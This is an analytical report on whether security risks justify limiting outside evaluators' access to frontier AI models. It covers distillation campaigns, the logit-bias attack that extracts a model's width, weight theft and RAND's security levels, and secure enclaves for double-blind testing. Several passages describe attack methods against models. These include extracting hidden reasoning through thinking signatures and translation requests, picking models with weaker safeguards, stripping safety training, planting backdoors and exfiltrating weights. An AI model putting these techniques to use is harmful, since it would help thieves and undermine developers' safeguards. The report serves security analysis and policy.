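OpenAI wrote to the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI's claim that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions by sending requests through third-party routers that hid their source. OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. It had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

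Anthropic published much more detail on 23 February. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access through large pools of fake accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

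Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and that Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

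In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. The periods overlap, so either Alibaba's traffic surged in the summer or Anthropic later found accounts it had missed.

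Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies, including the three it had named in February. The report says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the replies as their own models' work, and saved at least some of them for training. It also says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. A developer can do much less about the resale of genuine customers' conversations than about fake accounts, which it can ban.

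The US government also took up the accusations. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo on foreign distillation campaigns. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

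### How the accused replied, and what the evidence supports

The accused companies have said little about the details. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters about OpenAI's letter. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June letter. The article instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well. China's government has rejected the claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses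 them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Tian is right that distillation is common. Anthropic itself says that developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The same Tom's Hardware article relays a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used outputs from other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for early training data. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that the American developers have themselves been accused of using other people's work without permission. These are fair replies to the idea that training on somebody else's outputs is always theft, but they don't rebut the charge that the Chinese companies used false identities and stolen credentials.

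Anthropic can count the requests that reach its servers, so its totals are credible, though they don't all measure copying. Some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's requests came from customers who wanted an answer, and Zhipu, another of the seven companies, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already captured. Anthropic's account of who was behind the traffic is specific enough that the companies could dispute it point by point. But the public has only Anthropic's description of the evidence, and Anthropic also used the February report to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

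It is much less clear how much the copying helped. The three agencies call distillation "the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies wanted the data, but showing that they depended on it would take something like a comparison of the same model trained with and without it. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Kratsios's memo, as ASIS International summarises it, says only that distilled products can appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks.

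The advisory's dates also conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on sale until after mid-2025. The agencies may mean later versions of V3, but their stated period would still be wrong. They also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top publicly available line. Anthropic reports only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, presumably Zhipu's attempt, which Anthropic says failed.

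In February, Anthropic complained that the companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. A trade secret claim would probably be harder to make for ordinary answers, because Anthropic sells those to any customer it accepts. The hidden reasoning is a better candidate, since Anthropic works to keep customers from seeing it. Other laws may not help much either. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, points out that current US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

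### What token scores give away

A user with grey-box access can calculate a model's width, the number of internal values that feed its final layer, from the token scores. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues measured the width of several OpenAI models this way in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two illustrates this. For each prompt, it computes two internal numbers, which a fixed matrix turns into one score per token. Token A's score is the first number, B's is the second, C's is their sum, and D's is twice the first minus the second.

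| Prompt | Internal numbers (hidden from the outsider) | Scores for A, B, C, D (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The third list of scores is twice the first plus the second, so it contains nothing new. The same is true of the list from any further prompt, because every list is a mixture of the first two. An outsider who sees only the last column can therefore tell that the width is two. In a model of width 2,048, lists stop adding anything new after the first 2,048. Real scores contain rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point after which further lists added only noise. They tested six open models whose width they could look up, and came within one of the true width for five. The sixth, a small version of GPT-2, turned out to use only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

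OpenAI's API gave log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token that was already most likely. They compared the four scores with that token's score, subtracted the bias, and moved on to the next four. At four tokens per query, a full list of scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries, though each query is tiny.

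Carlini and colleagues found the width of OpenAI's ada model for about $1 and of its babbage model for about $2. Recovering the whole final matrix, up to a mathematical transformation that outputs alone cannot resolve, cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. Finding the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that recovering the full matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000 but did not extract them. OpenAI had permitted the experiment. It confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5.

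OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defenses, such as barring customers from using the bias and the log probabilities in the same query, or adding dummy dimensions to the final layer so the model looks wider than it is.

The attack reveals only the last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to deeper layers, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last one. Width is still a real secret, but a developer can give evaluators token scores without revealing it, because the method needs scores for more tokens than the model's width. An evaluator who only receives scores for the same 500 tokens cannot find a width of 8,192, and 500 is enough to measure how confident a model is in "yes" or "no".

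### How much text an evaluator takes

Distillation campaigns are usually far larger than audits. Goyal and colleagues' largest lie-detection audits used 3,000 queries per model. The table shows Anthropic's counts divided by 3,000.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Equivalent number of 3,000-query audits (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 50 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 1,130 |
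| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | 4,330 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 130 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 1,130 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 4,030 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 7,670 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 50,330 |

Alibaba's requests peaked at nearly 3 million a day. At that rate, a 3,000-query audit would take about a minute and a half.

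The comparison somewhat understates how much model output evaluators may need, because lie-detection queries are short and many dangerous-capability tests are long. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that an evaluator runs 200 software tasks ten times each and the model needs 100 calls per run. That makes 200,000 exchanges, more than DeepSeek's total in February. The transcripts would also contain a lot of coding and tool use, the skills that Anthropic says the copiers wanted most. If Anthropic is right that smaller collections still produce large gains, a complete archive of such tests would be worth something to a rival.

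A developer can deal with most of this risk by controlling where the transcripts are stored. An evaluator needs to run the tests and study the results, but it rarely needs its own copy of every transcript. If the transcripts stay on the developer's servers, a dishonest employee of the evaluator could remember a few passages but couldn't use the transcripts to train a model.

### Whether customers already have enough

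Anthropic's evidence gives evaluators a good answer to the distillation objection. The copiers it describes got in through fake accounts, stolen keys and resellers, without needing an evaluator. In September, Anthropic said that every attack it had found since February targeted publicly available models. Denying evaluators access to those models would do very little to stop a company that can already send millions of requests a day.

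In the February report, however, Anthropic listed security research programmes, educational accounts and start-ups among the routes that copiers most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Any law that opened models to a broad class of researchers would carry a similar risk, because a copier could pose as a researcher. The risk is smaller if access is limited to a handful of evaluators whose staff the developer has met.

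Developers can also reply that evaluators often see models that customers can't. Anthropic had found no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Restricted access may be the reason. If so, giving an evaluator access to such a model would give thieves a route to its outputs that they don't have now. The advantage to a copier depends on the release date. It lasts two weeks if customers will have the model in two weeks, but if the developer never means to release it, the outputs may stay exclusive for as long as the model remains ahead.

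"Helpful-only" versions, which were never trained to refuse, make the same problem worse. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. It then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Extracting the skills from a helpful-only model would have been easier still. This is a good reason to restrict who can query such a model and to log every query, but the public has its own interest in those precautions, separate from the developer's profits.

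Raw chains of thought are the hardest case because they are the best material for training a student model. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that it hid the raw reasoning from users partly for competitive advantage, and also for user experience and to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble. Anthropic says it withholds Claude's raw reasoning to make distillation harder.

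The copiers have still obtained some of the models' reasoning. Anthropic's API gives customers a "thinking signature", a reference that lets the model pick up its earlier reasoning on the next turn. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another company asked Claude for its reasoning in translation. One company tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique. The vast majority failed, but the company based a larger campaign on the ones that worked. Anthropic has since made Claude summarise its reasoning and, with Fable 5.1, stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that precede the reasoning.

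An evaluator who can read a model's raw reasoning has access that customers don't, and developers are right to treat that reasoning as valuable. But a copier needs the text in bulk, in a form it can train on. An evaluator checking whether a model is hiding an ability needs to search the reasoning and read the suspicious parts, which it can do on the developer's machines. The commercial argument is therefore strong against exporting the raw text but weak against letting an evaluator read it.

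Measures against distillation can also interfere with testing. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect copying. A regulator or researcher who tests a model through ordinary accounts may look like a copier, because both may send thousands of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow skill. The developer might then alter the model's answers without realising that the account belongs to a tester, and the tester, unaware of the change, would not be measuring the model's normal behaviour. An evaluator can guard against this by identifying itself to the developer and having its accounts exempted, but the developer would then know that a test is under way.

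## Theft of model weights by states: what outside evaluators add to the risk

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model at once, whereas distillation takes a large number of queries and copies only some of the model's abilities. The risk of weight theft is the most serious reason developers give for denying outsiders access. The strength of this objection depends on how much access to the weights evaluators get and how many other people already have similar access.

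### Why stolen weights are a different loss

Frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND, a US research organisation, quotes estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to run a model for a thousand tokens (RAND 2024). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost. They still need suitable hardware and a description of the model's architecture, though the structure of the weights may reveal that architecture.

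The developer also loses control of how people use the stolen copy, because its filters and account monitoring run on its own servers. The stolen copy will still tend to refuse harmful requests, because it was trained to, but the thief can remove that tendency with a little more training. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites researchers who did this to Llama 2-Chat, a model that Meta had published. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can fix its own copy but not the thief's.

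Leaked training methods do damage more slowly than stolen weights, because a rival still has to collect the data, pay for the computing power and train the model. But the damage may last longer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that obtained several years' worth of these improvements could use them in every model it trained afterwards, while a stolen model gradually becomes obsolete.

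Weights are easier to guard than methods because a developer can keep them on a few servers and monitor what leaves. Methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one. An evaluator who spends months interviewing staff will therefore increase the risk of leaked methods much more than the risk of stolen weights.

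### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. They interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
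| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, logged visitors, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
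| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It thought off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

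Little public information exists about which levels developers have reached since then. The speaker in *Security*, a talk FAR.AI published on data centres and model weights, gives a personal estimate but first warns that the matter is "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker adds that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, though this is becoming less common. A company that allows this falls short of SL2.

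Work on SL5 is at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is the first revision of a standard for data centres. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to make SL5 available to American companies in case it becomes strategically important. Neither document suggests that any developer has reached SL5.

A developer can probably say truthfully that a determined state might steal its weights, but that would be true even without evaluators, because the state can also target employees, suppliers and the network. To justify refusing an evaluator, the developer has to show that the evaluator would significantly increase this risk.

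The added risk depends partly on how many people already have access to the weights. Suppose five evaluators receive the same access as staff. If 500 employees already have it, the evaluators increase the number of people a spy could recruit by 1 per cent. If the developer has cut that number to 20, they increase it by 25 per cent. RAND's experts disagreed about whether developers need to make cuts that deep, and some insisted on a number in the low tens. The more seriously a developer takes security, therefore, the stronger its case against giving evaluators this kind of access. Evaluators who only send queries to the model don't add to the number of people with access to the weights.

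RAND's security levels don't support shutting out all outsiders. SL2 requires external security reviews, and SL3 requires attack tests by an elite external team that can see the system's design and code. SL4 lists "preventing third-party access" among its measures, but it also keeps every requirement of the lower levels, so a developer that wants to reach it has to let some outsiders in and vet them carefully. These outsiders test the company's defences rather than the model's behaviour, but they learn at least as much that would help a thief as model evaluators do.

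### How models and secrets have leaked

Employees are the most obvious route for theft. In 2025, the US Department of Justice brought new charges of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. He allegedly stole information about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its models, according to Hurel and colleagues. This information would help a rival build similar data centres but wouldn't give the rival a model. xAI has also sued a former engineer over trade secrets.

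Contractors and vendors are another route, as a 2026 case shows. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's offensive cyber capabilities. A small group from a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group kept using the model, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, for about two weeks before Bloomberg published the story.

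Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intruders had affected its core systems or got beyond the vendor's environment (The Next Web, 2026). It also reported revoking their access, according to a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC, 2026). Anthropic could lock the group out because it had used the model without taking the weights. If the group had copied the weights, revoking access would not have stopped it from running the model.

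The case supports developers' argument in one respect, because the group combined one company's login with facts leaked from another, and neither would necessarily have looked dangerous alone. An evaluator's login, or its notes on how a developer names and stores its models, could be used in the same way. But Anthropic had given vendors access for its own business reasons. A developer that accepts this risk from vendors needs to explain why it can't accept the same risk from an evaluator under the same controls.

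Customers have mostly taken outputs, through the distillation campaigns, rather than weights. They could get closer to the weights if a developer let them run a model on their own premises. RAND treats customer premises as a separate environment that needs its own protection.

The best-known leak of model weights came after Meta distributed LLaMA, then one of the more capable models, to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure and attribute it to a mixture of human and technical errors and inadequate protection. The leak is a strong argument against sending copies of the weights to outsiders, but that argument barely applies to evaluators who test a model on the developer's servers, since they never have a copy to pass on.

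None of the examples that Hurel and colleagues collected is a theft of a closed model's weights through an evaluator. That is only weak evidence that evaluators are safe, because few of them have had deep access to a closed model and there have been few chances for such a theft. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks, and such intruders typically go undetected for years. Hurel and colleagues also say that no comprehensive system exists for reporting incidents that involve frontier models. The same secrecy makes it impossible to show from the public record that evaluators are more dangerous than employees or vendors.

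### What RUSI's task force found

Hurel and her co-authors wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, which published it in May 2026. The paper draws on a task force that RUSI set up to work out how developers could give evaluators access securely. The task force held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and the authors consulted 39 experts in total, including people from AI companies, evaluators and governments. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project.

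The paper covers closed models, before and after release. It considers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not regulators or law enforcement, so its findings apply to mandated access only by analogy. A regulator's inspectors could leak the same information as a private evaluator, but the developer can't choose the inspectors or write their contract.

The task force identified seven risks. An outsider might steal the model, reconstruct the methods behind it, tamper with it, or bypass its safety training. Sensitive material might also leak by accident, attackers might steal an evaluator's login, or an evaluator's access might continue after the work ends. Hurel and colleagues treat an eighth item, using the model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the others.

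They then rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without that type of access, and "low" means the access contributes only indirectly. The table shows their ratings for the five risks that matter most here, with a dash where they thought the risk did not apply.

| Type of access | Model theft | Reconstructed methods | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins | Lingering access |
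|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| System settings | – | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | – | High |
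| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Reading the model's internals is the only kind of access rated high for theft, but the category is very broad. It covers evaluators who can read every weight, and so could copy the model, but also those who see only selected activations, which aren't enough to copy it. The high rating therefore doesn't justify refusing a request for the activations of a single layer. The medium rating for queries reflects distillation, since queries don't let anyone download the weights.

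Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change the model's internals the most dangerous type of access overall, because an attacker could plant a backdoor or remove safety controls for every later user. The risk is greatest if the evaluator works on the version the developer intends to release. The developer can avoid much of the danger by giving the evaluator a separate copy, kept on the developer's servers, and deleting it afterwards.

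The paper says that risks differ before and after a model's release, but the ratings don't distinguish between the two stages. The difference could be large, because a leak before release could reveal a model whose existence is secret and whose safeguards are unfinished. The ratings are also expert judgements, which the paper calls "merely indicative".

The paper also describes how a small breach can lead to a larger one. An attacker might steal the login of an evaluator who can only send queries, use it to learn how the developer's systems are connected, and look for a way to reach the weights. Hurel and colleagues give a comparable example from outside AI development. In 2025, thieves stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large amounts of customer data.

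For every risk except tampering with the model, the authors recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls. Against theft, they suggest secure enclaves, systems that don't allow exports, logged sessions, screening of evaluators' staff and a duty to destroy data. Against stolen logins, they suggest hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically when the work ends, and a check of the evaluator's own security before it gets any access. The developer is responsible for every technical control, while evaluators share responsibility for the contracts and most of the procedures. A developer that objects to access as insecure may therefore be the party best placed to fix the problem.

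Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers, evaluators and policymakers agree on names for levels of access, and suggest the three levels from Charnock and colleagues as a starting point. They also recommend that these groups develop common standards for granting, monitoring and ending access. Finally, they recommend that the groups collect evidence from real evaluations, including security incidents, and use it to revise the risk ratings.

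RUSI's online summary also recommends, more bluntly, that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. The paper argues that restrictions create risks too, because an evaluator with too little access may miss a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard and leave the model's users unknowingly exposed. Since the risks vary so much by type of access, the paper favours controls that fit each case over a blanket restriction. Google's support makes this conclusion somewhat more persuasive, because Google is one of the developers that would have to give evaluators access. But the paper doesn't compare the harm from a missed danger with the harm from stolen weights, so it doesn't show what to do when the controls are inadequate and the evaluation is urgent.

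### How long a terabyte takes to leave

One reason to think that controls can work is that frontier models are very large. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fill one terabyte. The table shows how long it would take to transfer them out by different routes, at speeds assumed for illustration.

| Route | Assumed speed | Time to send one terabyte (arithmetic) |
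|---|---|---|
| Open network link | 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| Link with a daily cap | 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days |
| Link with a tighter cap | 1 gigabyte a day | 2 years and 9 months |
| Text written to one evaluator | 100 tokens (about 400 bytes) a second | 79 years |
| Text written in 1,000 sessions at once | 400,000 bytes a second | 29 days |

A model's ordinary replies don't contain its weights, so to steal them through text, a thief would first have to break into the server and disguise pieces of the weights as replies. The table assumes that every byte of text carries a byte of the weights, which favors the thief. Even then, the theft would take longer than the rest of an evaluator's life if it relied on one evaluator reading replies as the model writes them. With 1,000 sessions running at once, it would take less than a month, so the developer has to limit the total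 amount of text sent across all sessions, not just the amount sent in each one.

The cap would hardly affect most evaluators. The large test programme described earlier involved 200,000 exchanges. At 1,000 tokens per reply, it would produce about 0.8 gigabytes of text, which is less than a thousandth of the size of the weights. An evaluator could export all of it in one day under the tighter cap.

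White-box work is harder to fit under a cap. Suppose the model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. The activations for a single 1,000-token reply would then take up two gigabytes, twice the daily cap. The evaluator would have to analyse them on the developer's servers and take away only the results, which is often practical. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors, for example, used 256 numbers per layer for each reply, so at two bytes per number, one layer's data for 3,000 replies would take up about 1.5 megabytes.

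Hardware-enforced limits on output are part of RAND's SL4, but RAND's experts argued heatedly about them. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt it. Both groups may be right in different settings. A developer that serves millions of customers sends out far more than a gigabyte of text a day, so it could not put a tight cap on its whole service, but it could easily cap a separate system built for a few evaluators.

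A cap also has gaps. A thief might compress the weights to half a byte each, losing some quality, and finish in half the time. Anyone who can plug a drive into the server can copy a terabyte onto a device small enough to hide, which is why RAND's higher security levels include guards and device inspections. A cap also doesn't protect methods, which an evaluator can remember.

### When a government restricts access

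Governments can also use security as a reason to keep evaluators out. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then suspended access for every customer because complying selectively would have been difficult. The suspension was temporary, and Fable models were on sale again by September.

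Hurel describes these events in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a RUSI commentary from the same month. The dispute concerned a jailbreak, an input that gets around a model's safety training, rather than stolen weights. The government feared that adversaries could exploit it. Ten days earlier, a presidential executive order had set out a voluntary scheme under which the US government would see certain models before anyone else. A classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers.

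Hurel calls this the "securitisation" of access, meaning that officials treat a question as an existential threat, which justifies exceptional measures and lets a small group decide with little public debate. She accepts that frontier models deserve some attention from security agencies. But she complains that neither the government nor the companies have published criteria for who counts as a trusted partner, and that people who are refused have no clear way to object. She contrasts this with the EU, where a published law sets out the regulator's power to demand access.

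She distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators, and for security researchers who use a model to find flaws in their own systems. Rules written for one group can easily affect the others. The June order, for instance, applied to "any foreign national". On its face, that would include the staff of a British evaluator testing a model at Anthropic's invitation, so the order would block an evaluation the developer wanted.

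Such an order may also make the original problem worse. Hurel argues that as models become more sophisticated, evaluators will need more access to help developers find weaknesses such as jailbreaks. If a government responds to a jailbreak by cutting off evaluators, the developer may be slower to find the next one. The government could still be right to suspend public access while the developer fixes a serious flaw, but that is a reason to exempt evaluators from the suspension.

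Hurel also worries that foreign governments that can lose access to a model overnight have a reason to build their own or to rely on Chinese models whose weights are public. Another worry is that, without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate with the US government alone, and one that has just fallen out with the government is in a poor position to refuse a request for access.

She proposes applying established security principles to governments as well as evaluators, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a set date. She asks, for example, whether the thirty days of early access in the executive order are the minimum needed for a cybersecurity review or just the period the parties could agree on. She concedes that standards bodies work slowly, and suggests that governments and developers start by agreeing on a shared vocabulary and publishing what triggers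 a review. This would be a modest change, but it would at least let an evaluator see which rule had kept it out.

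## Secure enclaves: testing a model without seeing or copying it

When an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, the weights stay where they are, but the developer can read the evaluator's questions. A developer that has seen a test can train its model to pass it, and may do so by accident if the questions end up in a later training set. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. A government agency that tests for knowledge of weapons may also need to hide its questions because the questions themselves are dangerous.

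*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), a paper by three Google researchers, explains that one side used to have to take a risk, because either the evaluator handed over its questions or the developer handed over its weights. A secure enclave is supposed to remove that risk for both by running the model on the questions inside a sealed part of a computer that neither side can look into.

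### How an enclave works

An enclave relies on a processor with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into it at the factory. When the enclave starts, the processor generates a key, which it uses to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory and destroys when the enclave stops. The data centre's owner could take out the memory chips and examine them, but would find only scrambled data.

Even with encryption, an evaluator needs to know which program is running inside the enclave, because a dishonest one could copy the questions out. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. The processor then signs the list of hashes with a private key derived from its secret numbers, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip. This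 signed list is called a hardware attestation. The attestation that METR obtained from OpenAI, by contrast, rested on the company's word.

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, the evaluator, or someone it trusts, can compile it and compare the hashes. The evaluator also sends a random number for the chip to include in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. The evaluator sends its questions only after everything matches, and encrypts them so that only this enclave can decrypt them.

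The two sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which supplies the certificates and keeps the lowest layers of software closed. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee.

All this protects one customer from the company that owns the computer, but a model evaluation has two customers who distrust each other. In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short public program that takes both balances, outputs whose is larger and deletes them. Each would check the attestation before sending in a balance.

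An evaluation is harder because the programs themselves contain secrets. The developer's code for running the model reveals its architecture, and the evaluator's code may reveal its method. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for such tests, lets each side hide parts of its code. The hidden parts may use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and no operation on the list can send data out of the enclave. The other side can't read the hidden parts, but it can be fairly confident that they won't leak its secrets.

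### One evaluation, step by step

The table follows the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe for OpenMined's software, PySyft.

| Step | What the developer can see | What the evaluator can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One side rents an enclave and starts it | The public software inside it | The same |
| 2. Each side requests an attestation and checks it | The hashes of that software | The same |
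| 3. Each side may upload a mock-up with invented contents, so that the other can write compatible code | Fake questions in the right format | A fake model that accepts the same commands |
| 4. Each side uploads its real material in encrypted form | Its own weights and code | Its own questions and code |
| 5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it | The evaluator's code, except the hidden parts | The developer's code, except the hidden parts |
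| 6. The enclave runs the test | Nothing | Nothing |
| 7. The enclave releases the result and shuts down | The result, if both sides agreed to this | The result, if both sides agreed to this |

The cloud company sees only encrypted data throughout. The side that rents the enclave can switch it off, but has no other special power.

The developer can veto any test, because nothing runs until both sides approve the code. That is reasonable when access is voluntary, but a regulator that used an enclave for a mandated test would need a rule for what happens when the developer refuses.

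### Three trials

OpenMined first tried this with two other organisations in 2024, Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. They used an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI work, in Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model OpenAI published in 2019, as a stand-in for its own models, and the Institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. The computation took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving it.

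OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed its main goal, which was to protect two organisations' real secrets. The pilot rehearsed the administrative process but protected nothing that was actually secret, and the evaluator could see GPT-2's whole architecture.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) added a public record. After a test, their enclave signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes it in a log. Someone who later uses the model in another enclave can check that it is the one that was tested. A developer therefore couldn't have a safe model tested and then sell a different one. It also couldn't answer a query with the model's response to a different query. Goyal and colleagues' probes had failed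 to detect that substitution from outputs alone.

The Cambridge researchers worked without a developer, using Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had published, on Amazon enclaves without GPUs. They compressed each parameter to four bits to fit the model into memory, and ran 500 prompts for each of three tests. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, at which a 1,000-token reply takes nine minutes. An ordinary GPU running the uncompressed model produced 202 tokens a second.

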